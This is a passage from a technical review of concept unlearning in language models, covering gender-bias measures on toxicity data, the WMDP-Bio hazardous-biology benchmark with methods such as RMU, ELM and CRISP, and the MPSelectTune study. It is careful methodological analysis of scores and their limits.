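If that is right, the main task is closer to detecting prejudice than to predicting toxicity. Sahoo and colleagues distinguish the two. Swearing about a bad experience is toxic but not biased, while "All Asian people are bad drivers" is biased but, by their account, not toxic. The identity-attack filter has also removed nearly all harmless comments, so the model would have to decide which apparent attacks express a prejudice. That question is narrower and more disputable than whether a comment is rude.

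It also affects the chance level for the main task. In the published dataset, a model that always answered "toxic" would score 80%. Nag and colleagues may have used a more balanced sample, since their BERT baseline scores only 69%, but they do not give the proportions.

The conversion from scores to labels is clearer in Hugging Face's *civil comments gender*, a dataset made from the same comments. It lists the original scores next to the new labels, so anyone can check the labels or try a different threshold. For instance, a comment about girls forced into marriage has a toxicity score of 0, a female score of 0.6 and a male score of 0, so its labels are "benign" and "female". Another option is to collect both labels from the start, as Botella, Consuegra-Ayala and colleagues (2025) did for Spanish tweets annotated for violence and gender.

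### How much a small test set can show

Even with perfect labels, a score on a few dozen comments is imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent comments is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which for p = 0.5 is 0.5/√n. The table shows what this means for a model that guesses gender at random.

| Comments | Number | Standard error | Range of 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender category, test set | 41 | 7.8 points | 35–65% |
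| Gender category, whole dataset | 358 | 2.6 points | 45–55% |

A score of 40% or 60% on the 41 test comments would be quite compatible with guessing. Testing on all 358 comments would give a much more precise score, but 293 of them are in the training set, so a method that fine-tunes on that set can't be fairly tested on them.

Nag and colleagues do not report the size of their ToxicBias test set, but it may be about 200 comments. They average each score over 12 prompt types, so 200 comments would give 2,400 answers per score, and all 14 of their Llama-2 accuracies on this dataset are within a hundredth of a point of a multiple of 1/2,400. The Llama-3.1 scores fit less well, so this estimate is shaky. If it is correct, most of the comments must come from outside the gender category's test set, which has only 41, and this is consistent with the sample prompt.

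With 200 comments, the standard error for one prompt is about 3.5 points. Averaging over 12 prompts reduces it to about 1 point if the model guesses independently for each prompt, but leaves it at 3.5 if the model gives the same answer to a comment whatever the prompt.

The small size of the gender category also makes training harder. One of the classifiers that Sahoo and colleagues trained was 95% accurate at detecting gender bias, but its recall, averaged equally across the two classes (comments with and without gender bias), was only 50%. It apparently reached this accuracy by never predicting gender bias.

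The original Jigsaw data would allow a far more precise test. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set in which 2,112 comments mention men and 2,602 mention women. A two-label test would have to leave out any comments that mention both, or set a rule for them. Unless there are very many of these, the standard error would be under one percentage point.

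### Subgroup AUC

A model that can no longer tell whether a comment mentions a man or a woman might still rate harmless comments about women as toxic. To detect this kind of bias, Borkan and colleagues developed measures based on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, and AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every toxic comment above every non-toxic one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

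They split the comments into those that mention a group, the subgroup, and all the others, the background. Then they calculate three AUCs:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and non-toxic comments within the subgroup.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with non-toxic comments from the subgroup. It is low when harmless comments about the group get scores that are too high.
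- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic comments from the background with toxic comments from the subgroup. It is low when the classifier overlooks toxic comments about the group.

Here is a small invented example with eight comments.

| | Scores of non-toxic comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention women | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| All others | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8 |

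Both toxic comments about women score higher than both non-toxic ones, so the subgroup AUC is 4/4, or 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the toxic comments that are not about women, which score 0.5 and 0.8, with the non-toxic comments about women, which score 0.3 and 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, but the toxic comment at 0.5 scores below the non-toxic one at 0.6, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

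A website that removes every comment scoring 0.5 or more will delete a harmless comment about women. If it raises the threshold to 0.65 to keep that comment, it will leave a toxic one online. No single threshold classifies all eight comments correctly, even though the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic comments perfectly within each group.

Smaller shifts in scores can leave the order of toxic and non-toxic comments unchanged, and the AUCs don't detect them. To measure these shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares the scores of subgroup and background comments with the same label. For non-toxic comments, the gap is one half minus the probability that a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment. Zero is ideal. In the example, the gap is 0.5, the maximum, because both non-toxic comments about women score higher than both of the other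 non-toxic comments.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective. One of their test sets consisted of simple template sentences that are clearly toxic or clearly harmless, partly because the measures assume reliable labels. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a BPSN AUC of only 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. A later version, trained to reduce this problem, had an AUC of 0.91. For "female", both versions had an AUC of 1.0. On real comments, "male" was also among the identities with the least bias towards toxicity. Gender may therefore be a fairly mild case of the problem these measures were meant to find, at least for women and men.

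Sahoo and colleagues used the same three AUCs, with "biased" in place of "toxic". Their classifier had flagged a harmless question about whether something came in men's sizes. They added 7,219 counter-narratives, which are replies that rebut prejudice, including 661 about women. This gave the classifier many examples that mention a group without attacking it. For comments about women, all three AUCs rose from 0.81 to between 0.93 and 0.94.

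General damage to a classifier can improve simpler fairness scores, but it doesn't improve the AUCs. Islam and colleagues trained BERT on Jigsaw comments with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any single example. Under the strictest privacy setting, the share of toxic comments it caught fell from 81% to 64%. Its error rates for comments that mention a group and for other comments moved closer together, so equality of odds, a standard fairness score, improved. But subgroup AUC fell by 0.08 for comments mentioning women and by 0.10 for comments mentioning men, because the model had become worse at recognising toxicity in both.

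### What removing gender should achieve

An ideal profession classifier can ignore gender, because a surgeon's gender has no bearing on whether she is a surgeon. It is less clear that a toxicity classifier can ignore it, because the target of an attack can be part of what makes a comment toxic. "Beginners can't drive" is a complaint about inexperience, but "women can't drive" is sexist. A model that can't recognise that the second comment is about a gender lacks some of the evidence it needs to classify the comment correctly.

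A model could in principle detect that a comment insults people for their gender without identifying which gender, so it would score 50% on the male-or-female question. This seems the most defensible aim for the test. Swapping "women" and "men" in a comment should usually not change whether the model classifies it as sexist.

A toxicity prediction should not always stay the same when the gender in a comment is swapped. Unlike "men belong in the kitchen", "women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old argument for keeping women out of public life. Many raters would probably find the comment about women more toxic, and a model that treated the two alike would miss a real difference. How much the prediction should depend on which gender a comment attacks is partly a question of moderation policy, which a dataset cannot settle.

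Concept accuracy also misses the error that moderators have most reason to worry about, which is flagging harmless comments because they mention gender. A model could mark every comment that mentions a man or a woman as toxic and still answer the gender question at random. Its concept accuracy would be at chance, but "You are a good woman" would be deleted. A low BPSN AUC for comments about women would reveal this error, but comparing women with men would not, because the model makes the same error for both.

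Toxicity and gender are much less correlated in the Jigsaw data than profession and gender are in the biographies. The share of toxic comments differs by only 1.35 percentage points between comments that mention men and those that mention women. By the formula from He and colleagues, knowing whether a comment is toxic would let you guess its gender label correctly only about 50.7% of the time in a balanced set. With a correlation this weak, removing gender should reduce accuracy very little. The correlation might be stronger in the filtered ToxicBias sample, but Nag and colleagues do not report how often each gender occurs with each toxicity label.

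A weak correlation also makes the spuriousness score harder to interpret, because toxicity prediction has no obvious equivalent of the male nurse in profession prediction. Comments mentioning men and those mentioning women are toxic almost equally often, and Nag and colleagues do not say which gender they pair with toxicity.

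## Biological-weapon question answering and the WMDP-Bio dataset

WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that could help somebody develop a biological weapon. It is part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which also covers cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Unlike the prompts in the two gender tests, these questions don't give away the answer, so a score near the chance level of 25% is better evidence that the model has lost some knowledge. The main difficulty is that methods that lower the WMDP-Bio score can also remove knowledge of ordinary virology, and the usual three scores barely reflect this loss.

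### Questions close to the danger

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels because a public test of how to build a weapon would teach people how to build one. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, is worth keeping. Instructions that somebody could use directly are too dangerous to publish, even as test questions. WMDP-Bio covers the level in between, which includes expert-level virology. Somebody would probably need this knowledge to create a new pathogen, so a model that loses it should also become less useful for the later, more dangerous steps.

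The researchers chose topics by listing the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through design, building and testing to release, and asking what an attacker would need to know at each stage. They included nothing specific on releasing pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The dataset has 233 questions on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 228 on other dual-use virology, 228 on viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy) and 135 on ways of widening access to pathogens. The remaining 449 cover the history of biological weapons and techniques for reconstructing and editing viruses.

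Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000. The researchers removed any question that an expert thought too sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. The questions mostly concern offensive knowledge, because making a model forget laboratory safety would be harmful.

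One objection is that a lack of equipment and materials, rather than a lack of knowledge, stops people from making biological weapons. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around such obstacles. They add that knowing about a more dangerous pathogen raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain. These are reasonable arguments for testing knowledge, but they don't show how much a given drop in the score reduces the risk.

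### Why the number of questions varies between papers

Li and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2024 with 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 were about biology. The current version has 3,668, with 1,273 about biology. According to the project's notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the team dropped some biology questions in April 2024 because they had too little potential for misuse, after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI pointed them out. The team also dropped some very long questions about cyberattacks and fixed formatting errors.

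The biology set therefore lost 247 questions, about one in six. Recent studies use the smaller set. For example, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 biology questions. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023 that most of these studies use, scored 65.5% on the original set and 63.7% on the smaller set.

### What a method may learn from

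An unlearning method may use the forget set but not the test questions. The forget set consists of biology papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. It has about 24,500 entries in the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face.

This rule is less strict than it sounds, because the forget set includes the papers that the experts used to write the questions. A method that suppressed only the contents of those papers could still score well. A harder test would use questions based on papers outside the forget set.

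Li and colleagues also built a retain set of general biology papers, leaving out every paper in the forget set and any others that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. A harmless paper on how a virus spreads in hospitals might well contain such a keyword, so the retain set may include rather little ordinary virology, the subject that most needs protecting during unlearning.

Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for their own method instead of the biology papers because it worked better. The biology papers were so similar to the forget set that the model relearned some of the same material from them.

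### From CUT to RMU

The original method, CUT, trained the model to shift its internal vectors for hazardous text in the direction of a prompt about being a novice. Li and colleagues later found in experiments that the direction made no difference and that CUT worked because it made the vectors much longer. They replaced the novice direction with a random one, which gave a simpler method, RMU, with the same performance. CUT therefore probably disrupted the model's processing of hazardous text rather than turning an expert into a novice.

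Both methods minimise a loss with two parts,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain.

For RMU, the parts are

L_forget = average over hazardous text of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²,

L_retain = average over harmless text of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖².

Here t is a token, h_old(t) is the original model's vector for that token at one chosen layer, and h_new(t) is the corresponding vector in the model being trained. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed during training. The number c sets the target vector's length, and α sets how strongly the method keeps the model's vectors for harmless text close to the originals. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

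The forget term gives every hazardous token the same target. If the term reached zero, the name of a virus and the name of a laboratory technique would have identical vectors, and the later layers could not distinguish them. In practice, training stops well before that, but the later layers still receive vectors unlike any they were trained on, which is why RMU models often produce gibberish about the forgotten subject instead of a wrong answer or a refusal.

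The table gives percentage accuracy before and after unlearning. The first row gives the original paper's results on the original questions. College biology and virology are MMLU subjects.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 65.3 → 64.6 | 52.4 → 22.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
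| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

RMU clearly outperformed the three older methods that Li and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of these, SCRUB, reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy only to 43.8% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points.

The chemistry questions serve as a control, because Li and colleagues removed knowledge of biology and cyberattacks together but left chemistry alone. They were unsure that removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the damage to general ability. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after RMU, so the method had not broken the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions or made it fail on anything that sounds dangerous.

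### The loss of virology

After unlearning with either method, Zephyr-7B did no better than guessing on the virology questions in MMLU. Li and colleagues describe this material as introductory, the kind a nursing student might need, and acknowledge that RMU removes too much.

Since the models start from different scores, it helps to compare removal fractions. The removal fraction is the drop in accuracy divided by the largest drop possible, from the starting score down to chance. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, it is

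(63.7 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 25) = 84%

on WMDP-Bio and

(52.4 − 25.9) / (52.4 − 25) = 97%

on virology. MMLU has only 166 virology questions, so the difference between the two fractions could easily be luck. But there is no sign that the method distinguished between dangerous and ordinary virology. It did somewhat better on Mixtral-8x7B, where the fractions are 82% and 63%.

The virology questions may be poor. GPT-4 scored 93.9% on college biology but only 58.2% on virology, and Yi-34B had a similar gap. A model that knows so much biology should know more introductory virology than that, so quite a few of the virology questions probably have wrong or unclear answers in the official key. If so, 52.4% was close to the best score possible in practice, and Zephyr-7B lost nearly all the virology knowledge that the test can measure.

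This barely shows in the overall MMLU score. Only 166 of the roughly 14,000 questions are about virology, so a 26.5-point drop there lowers the average by 0.3 points. A reader who saw only that WMDP-Bio had fallen by half and MMLU by one point would conclude that the method was precise.

Accuracy on college biology fell much less, from 65.3% to 64.6% under CUT, a difference of one question out of 144, and by seven questions under RMU. The damage therefore depends on how close a subject is to the forget set. Li and colleagues attribute this to their use of Wikitext as the retain set, since it contains nothing that would help the method distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

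A company that runs its model on its own servers could limit the harm from unlearning by serving the unlearned model to the public and giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the original. It would have to check who those users are and what they want the model for. A student without approval would still get the worse model.

### ELM

RMU tells the model what its vectors should look like but not what it should write. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, started from the writing instead. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), uses the model's own sense of what an expert would write. It compares how likely a piece of text is after a prompt such as "You are an expert in bioweapons" with how likely it is after a prompt about something harmless. It then trains the model towards the probabilities

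P_new(X) ∝ P(X) · (P(X | harmless) / P(X | expert))^η,

where X is the text and η sets the strength of the change.

Suppose the model gives a technical term a probability of 40% as the next word. The probability is 60% after the expert prompt and 20% after the harmless prompt. With η = 1, the term gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.13, and all other words together get 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.4, or 1.2. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the term a probability of 10%. Words that are equally likely after both prompts keep their relative weights, so ordinary grammar should mostly be unaffected.

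The loss also has a retain term, which keeps the model's predictions unchanged on the retain set, and a fluency term, which trains it to write fluently when asked about the forgotten subject. Gandikota and colleagues tested the method without each term. Without the retain term, the WMDP-Bio score fell to 24.3%, the lowest in their study, but the model had become useless, with MMLU also down to 23.6%. Without the fluency term, both scores were close to those of the full method, but the model wrote gibberish about biology. Neither WMDP-Bio nor MMLU measures that problem, because the model only has to choose a letter.

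With the full ELM method, Zephyr-7B fell from 64.4% to 29.7% on WMDP-Bio and from 58.5% to 56.6% on MMLU. The RMU version scored 30.5% and 57.5% in the same study, so the two methods performed similarly on these measures. ELM's advantage is in the text it produces. The RMU model's answers to the test questions were more than twice as hard for a separate language model to predict as ELM's, which is a sign of incoherent writing. ELM's text was still less predictable than the original model's, and some of it made little sense.

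Gandikota and colleagues downloaded the RMU model that Li and colleagues published and measured its WMDP-Bio score as 30.5%. Li and colleagues had measured 31.2%, apparently with the same model and questions. Small differences in software or settings can evidently shift a score by 0.7 points, so ELM's 0.8-point lead over RMU means very little.

ELM does not solve the virology problem either. Gandikota and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) found that both ELM and RMU lowered accuracy on MMLU subjects close to the forgotten material.

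### CRISP

RMU changes the whole vector for a piece of hazardous text, including any parts that encode harmless information. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, tried to change only the relevant parts. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any given token. People can often work out what a feature represents.

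CRISP counts how many tokens activate each feature in the hazardous texts and in the harmless biology texts, and picks the features with the largest difference. Of these, it keeps the ones whose total activity is also high on the hazardous texts relative to the harmless ones. It then fine-tunes the model to stop activating these features on hazardous text while keeping its vectors for harmless text the same. This changes the model's weights, so the autoencoder is not needed afterwards.

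Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with ELM and RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. They tried 200 settings for each method, chose the best setting using half of the questions, and reported scores on the other half. In the table, "retained biology" refers to high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. Another language model graded fluency from 0 to 2.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | Retained biology | MMLU | Fluency |
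|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP is the best of the three methods on every measure in the table. It loses under 3 points on retained biology, compared with 9 for RMU. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, RMU and ELM lower the WMDP-Bio score about 2 points more than CRISP does, but they damage everything else more.

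However, the biology check leaves out virology, the subject that RMU damaged most. CRISP may damage it too, because one of the features it suppresses in Llama-3.1-8B responds to viral infections in mammals. Much of virology concerns such infections, and a doctor asking about influenza needs that knowledge as much as an attacker does. Ashuach and colleagues show the CRISP model writing a sensible sentence about how viruses replicate, where the RMU model repeated fragments and the ELM model changed the subject, but one sentence is too little to show how much virology the CRISP model retains.

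The overall score is the harmonic mean of five measures, so a low value on any of them lowers it sharply. CRISP scores 60.1, RMU 52.5 and ELM 33.9. The original model, with all its hazardous knowledge intact, scores 56.6, which is higher than RMU and ELM. Someone who cares mainly about biological weapons would hardly agree with that ranking, so the choice of weights matters a good deal.

The two older methods, ELM and RMU, rank in the opposite order to the one Gandikota and colleagues found. On the very similar Llama3-8B, they reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 33.3% with ELM but only to 49.4% with RMU, and RMU also reduced MMLU by 22 points. The most likely explanation is a difference in tuning. Gandikota and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings for RMU on this model, all with c = 6.5, the value Li and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues had needed c = 300 for two other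 models. The result of a comparison between unlearning methods can thus depend on how thoroughly researchers tune the methods they are not proposing.

### Editing only where harmless text has nothing to lose

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the model's own weights unchanged and insert small adapters that multiply the vectors at certain layers by a matrix. The matrix is meant to change the vectors for hazardous text without changing those for harmless text.

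Put the vectors for the harmless text side by side as the columns of a matrix H_R. If E is the change to the adapter, the harmless vectors change by E·H_R, so this product should be close to zero. To arrange this, Wang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of H_R·H_Rᵀ, which are the directions in which the harmless vectors vary, and keep only those with an eigenvalue below a small threshold γ. Harmless text hardly uses these directions. If E acts only on them, then

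‖E·H_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖,

so a smaller threshold gives stronger protection.

Within these directions, the method pushes the hazardous vectors away from the model's original answers. For each token, it finds a vector that would make the model more confident of the original answer and uses the exact opposite vector as the target. The best E is calculated with a formula, so the adapter doesn't need gradual training. In experiments on WMDP and a benchmark about fictitious authors, Wang and colleagues found that the method was more effective at unlearning than existing methods.

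Let N be the projection onto the directions that harmless text hardly uses, and let H_F hold the hazardous vectors. The edit changes the hazardous vectors by E·N·H_F. If hazardous text lies entirely in directions that harmless text also uses, then N·H_F = 0 and no permitted edit can affect it. A paper about a dangerous virus and one about a vaccine presumably share many directions. Keeping the vaccine paper in the retain set therefore limits how much dangerous material the method can remove, but leaving it out may damage what the model knows about vaccines. Changing the threshold γ only shifts the balance between these two losses.

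Since the original weights never change, anyone with the files can delete the adapters and recover the original model. This doesn't matter if a company offers its model only through its own servers, but it rules the method out for models that anyone can download. RMU isn't safe for downloadable models either, because Li and colleagues found that further training restored a model's knowledge of cyberattacks.

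### What a score just above 25% means

A model that guesses at random on 1,273 questions will score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time, a much narrower range than for the few dozen gender comments in the ToxicBias test set. Zephyr-7B's score of 31.2% after RMU is therefore clearly better than guessing. So is CRISP's 30.9%, even though Ashuach and colleagues used only half of the questions.

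The remaining 6 points could be leftover knowledge, but they could also come from hints in the answer options. In many multiple-choice tests the correct answer tends to be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or one option is plainly absurd. A model can exploit this without knowing any biology. If hints give away a share s of the questions and the model guesses on the rest, its score is

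s + (1 − s) / 4.

For a score of 31.2%, s is 8.3%, so hints in about one question out of twelve would be enough to explain all of the above-chance accuracy that remains after RMU.

If there are such hints, 25% is the wrong target. A model that has lost all the hazardous knowledge but can still read carefully should score a little higher. A score of exactly 25% may mean the model has lost the ability to compare four sentences about viruses, which is damage rather than successful unlearning. Researchers could check for hints by showing the original model the four options without the question. Its accuracy would be a more realistic chance level, and they could separately analyze the questions it gets wrong.

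The scores of models that have not undergone unlearning suggest that many of the questions are fairly easy. Gemma-2-2B, a very small model by current standards, scored 55.3% on WMDP-Bio in the study by Ashuach and colleagues. It did no better on high-school and college biology, and it scored only 46.3% on MMLU as a whole. Hints could explain this, and so could the choice of subject. Li and colleagues wanted questions that would be safe to publish, and they say that an unskilled person could find some of the material through routine online searches.

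### From the questions to the weapons

Li and colleagues treat the score as an indirect measure of danger. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be harmless, because it might know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan.

WMDP-Bio is also too easy a test to distinguish between the strongest models. GPT-4, released in 2023, already scored 82.2%. Today's best models are far more capable, but they can score at most about 18 points higher. The benchmark remains useful for unlearning research, where low scores are the ones of interest and the models are usually small. The experiments in *Distinguishable Deletion* still used Zephyr-7B in 2026.

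A low score suggests that a model lacks dangerous knowledge only if the middle level of knowledge, which the public questions test, is a good proxy for the dangerous level above it. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Before RMU, Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, and the two scores were also close after RMU. So RMU also made the model fail on more dangerous material than the public test contains.

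This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. With 122 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so fairly large differences could go unnoticed. The comparison covers only one model, before and after one method. The same team collected the withheld and published questions for the same test, so any hints in the answer options would probably affect both sets. Although the withheld questions were too sensitive to publish, they are still multiple-choice and don't test whether the model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work.

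A low score is also harder to interpret when it comes from unlearning. An ordinary model that fails the questions has usually never learned the answers. RMU trains a model to process a certain kind of text badly, and the test questions are that kind of text. The model may fail because RMU removed the knowledge, or because the wording of the questions triggers the disruption and prevents the model from using knowledge it still has.

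## MPSelectTune, a study that runs one method on all three tasks

Nag and colleagues ran one unlearning method, MPSelectTune, on the biographies, the toxic comments and the biology questions. They presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and published a longer study in July 2026. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the method brings concept accuracy to within nine points of chance on all three tasks, if the genders are balanced, and barely affects the main task. This is a strong result by the usual score, but much weaker evidence that the model has stopped using gender or lost its knowledge of biology, because the biographies apparently still contain the job title and the training uses questions from WMDP-Bio itself.

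### One prompt for both labels

In every prompt, MPSelectTune asks the model for both the main label and the concept label. For a biography, the prompt starts with an instruction to predict the profession and gender, a list of the 28 professions and two genders, and the required answer format, "profession, gender". It then gives two to five examples with correct answers, such as "dentist, Female", followed by the biography to classify.

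The biology version pairs a WMDP-Bio question with a SciQ question, such as one asking what happens when two waves combine and cancel each other out. The model must answer with two letters, one per question. After successful unlearning, it should get the SciQ letter right and guess the other. The study also covers RT-Gender, where the main task is the sentiment of a reply to a social media post and the concept is gender, and Adult Census, where the main task is whether a person earns over $50,000 a year and the concept is race.

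A joint prompt is a demanding test of selectivity because the model must answer one question well and another badly in the same short reply. The worked examples make this harder because they show correct concept labels, which can lead the model to continue the pattern.

MPSelectTune uses prompts with two to five examples, chosen by one of three rules, which makes 12 prompt types. The "random" rule picks all the examples at random. The "half-random" rule picks at least half for their similarity and the rest at random. The third rule also starts with similar examples but fills the rest of the prompt with dissimilar ones. Under this rule, a prompt with five examples has three similar and two dissimilar ones.

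### Four losses and two stages

Nag and colleagues turn each training text into 12 prompts, one of each type. They report 8,400 training examples for the biographies, which may be 700 biographies with 12 prompts each. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

The training objective adds up four losses. The task loss rewards the correct profession, and the concept loss pushes the model away from the correct gender. A next-word loss is the ordinary objective for language models. The format loss keeps the answer in the required form:

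L_format = −(1/N) · Σ log(v_j + ε).

Here N is the number of positions in the answer, v_j is the total probability the model gives to the tokens allowed at position j, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose only "Male" and "Female" are allowed at the gender position. If the model gives each 45%, the loss there is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gives each 5% and the rest to other words, the loss is about 2.3. The format loss depends on the combined probability of the two genders, not on which one is more probable.

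After this first stage, which the researchers call MPTune, they measure concept accuracy separately for each prompt type. In the second stage, they fine-tune the model again with the same losses, using only the prompt type with the highest concept accuracy. The two stages together are called MPSelectTune.

The researchers also left out three of the losses in turn, using Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on the biographies.

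| Training objective | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 99.8% | 55.6% |
| Without the format loss | 96.1% | 71.8% |
| Without the task loss | 89.5% | 63.4% |
| Without the concept loss | 99.1% | 98.8% |

Nearly all the unlearning depends on the concept loss. The result without the format loss is more surprising. The model often answered the gender question with something other than "Male" or "Female", so someone reading its replies might have thought it had forgotten. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers, the correct gender was usually more likely. The format loss therefore prevents a method from appearing to succeed by avoiding the question.

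### Results on the three tasks

The table gives main-task accuracy, then concept accuracy, for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the 12 prompt types. Plain fine-tuning trains the model on the correct labels for both questions, with no attempt to unlearn anything.

| Dataset | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | MPSelectTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 90.1% / 96.3% | 99.4% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 56.6% |
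| ToxicBias | 77.7% / 83.4% | 90.1% / 94.3% | 89.9% / 58.3% |
| SciQ with WMDP-Bio | 68.4% / 61.3% | 76.5% / 68.7% | 75.4% / 29.9% |

Main-task accuracy rises by 7 to 12 points because the model is trained on the task, not because of unlearning. Plain fine-tuning raises it by about 0.2 points more on each gender dataset and 1.1 points more on SciQ, so the method reduces concept accuracy with little loss on the main task. MMLU accuracy falls from 65.0% to between 62.8% and 64.3%.

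### The case for training on the worst prompt type

The choice of examples in the prompt strongly affects concept accuracy. After the first stage on the biographies, Llama-2 named the correct gender 49.6% of the time with five examples under the similar-and-dissimilar rule, but 72.1% of the time with two examples under the half-random rule. The average of 61.6% understates what someone trying to extract gender could learn by picking the prompt that works best.

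Training on the worst prompt type might also help with the others, because they probably depend to some extent on the same gender signal that still reaches the answer in the worst type. Where gender accuracy is already near 50%, further training has little left to remove and may push the model towards the wrong gender. Training on all 12 types equally therefore puts much of the effort where there is least to gain.

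The results fit this account. The second stage reduced the highest gender accuracy for any type from 72.1% to 62.7%, and the average from 61.6% to 55.6%. Average concept accuracy also fell by 0.3 to 7 points for both Llama models on all five datasets, while main-task accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. Worst-type training therefore improved the average as well as the worst case, which is the strongest evidence for the approach.

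However, the second stage also roughly doubles the training time. On the biographies, the first stage took 4.58 hours and the second another 4.48. Nag and colleagues list the same number of computing operations for one stage as for two, but that is almost certainly not the total for a run twice as long. A fair control would train on all 12 types again in the second stage, or on one type chosen at random. Without such a control, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the worst type and how much from training longer.

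The researchers also trained on half of the prompt types and tested on the other half, again with Llama-2 on the biographies. Gender accuracy on the unseen types was 58.0% after MPTune and 56.3% after MPSelectTune, compared with 70.5% for SKU and 76.5% for ICUL, two older methods. This suggests the unlearning did not depend on having seen a particular prompt type. But the researchers report that the types used for training had above-average concept accuracy, so the unseen half was probably easier than average. The advantage of the second stage also shrank from 6 points to under 2.

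The prompt types differ only in their examples. The sample prompts suggest that the instruction and the answer format stay the same. The study therefore does not test whether the model would reveal gender if someone asked "Is this person a man or a woman?", left out the profession, or asked for a one-sentence summary, which would probably contain a pronoun.

### The spuriousness score

Low gender accuracy does not show that a model ignores gender when it predicts a profession. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) illustrates this with a model that compresses a profession feature and a gender feature into a single number. Whether the model uses only the profession feature or mixes in some gender, a classifier predicts profession perfectly from that number but gets gender right only half the time. Training favors the mixture because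 it separates the professions by a wider margin.

They therefore proposed the spuriousness score. A model that relies on gender should do badly on minority cases such as male nurses. The score compares its accuracy with that of a "clean" classifier that does not use gender:

score = |1 − accuracy of the model / accuracy of the clean classifier|,

with both accuracies measured on the minority cases. A score of zero is best. To get a clean classifier, Kumar and colleagues train one on data with a single concept value, for instance biographies of women only. If everybody in the training data is a woman, the classifier cannot learn that gender helps to predict the profession. In an experiment on tweets, they found that training a model to defeat a gender classifier did not noticeably reduce its spuriousness score.

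Nag and colleagues extend the score to many professions by pairing each with a gender, so that the minority cases include male nurses and female doctors. They make two clean models, one with only men in the worked examples and one with only women, and report the larger of the two scores. These models are "clean" in a weaker sense, because changing the examples does not change the weights. If the weights associate nurses with women, the association may well persist even when the prompt contains only men. The researchers acknowledge that examples influence a model less than training does, and that this lowers their scores.

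The score can differ sharply from concept accuracy. The table shows the results for Llama-2 on the biographies.

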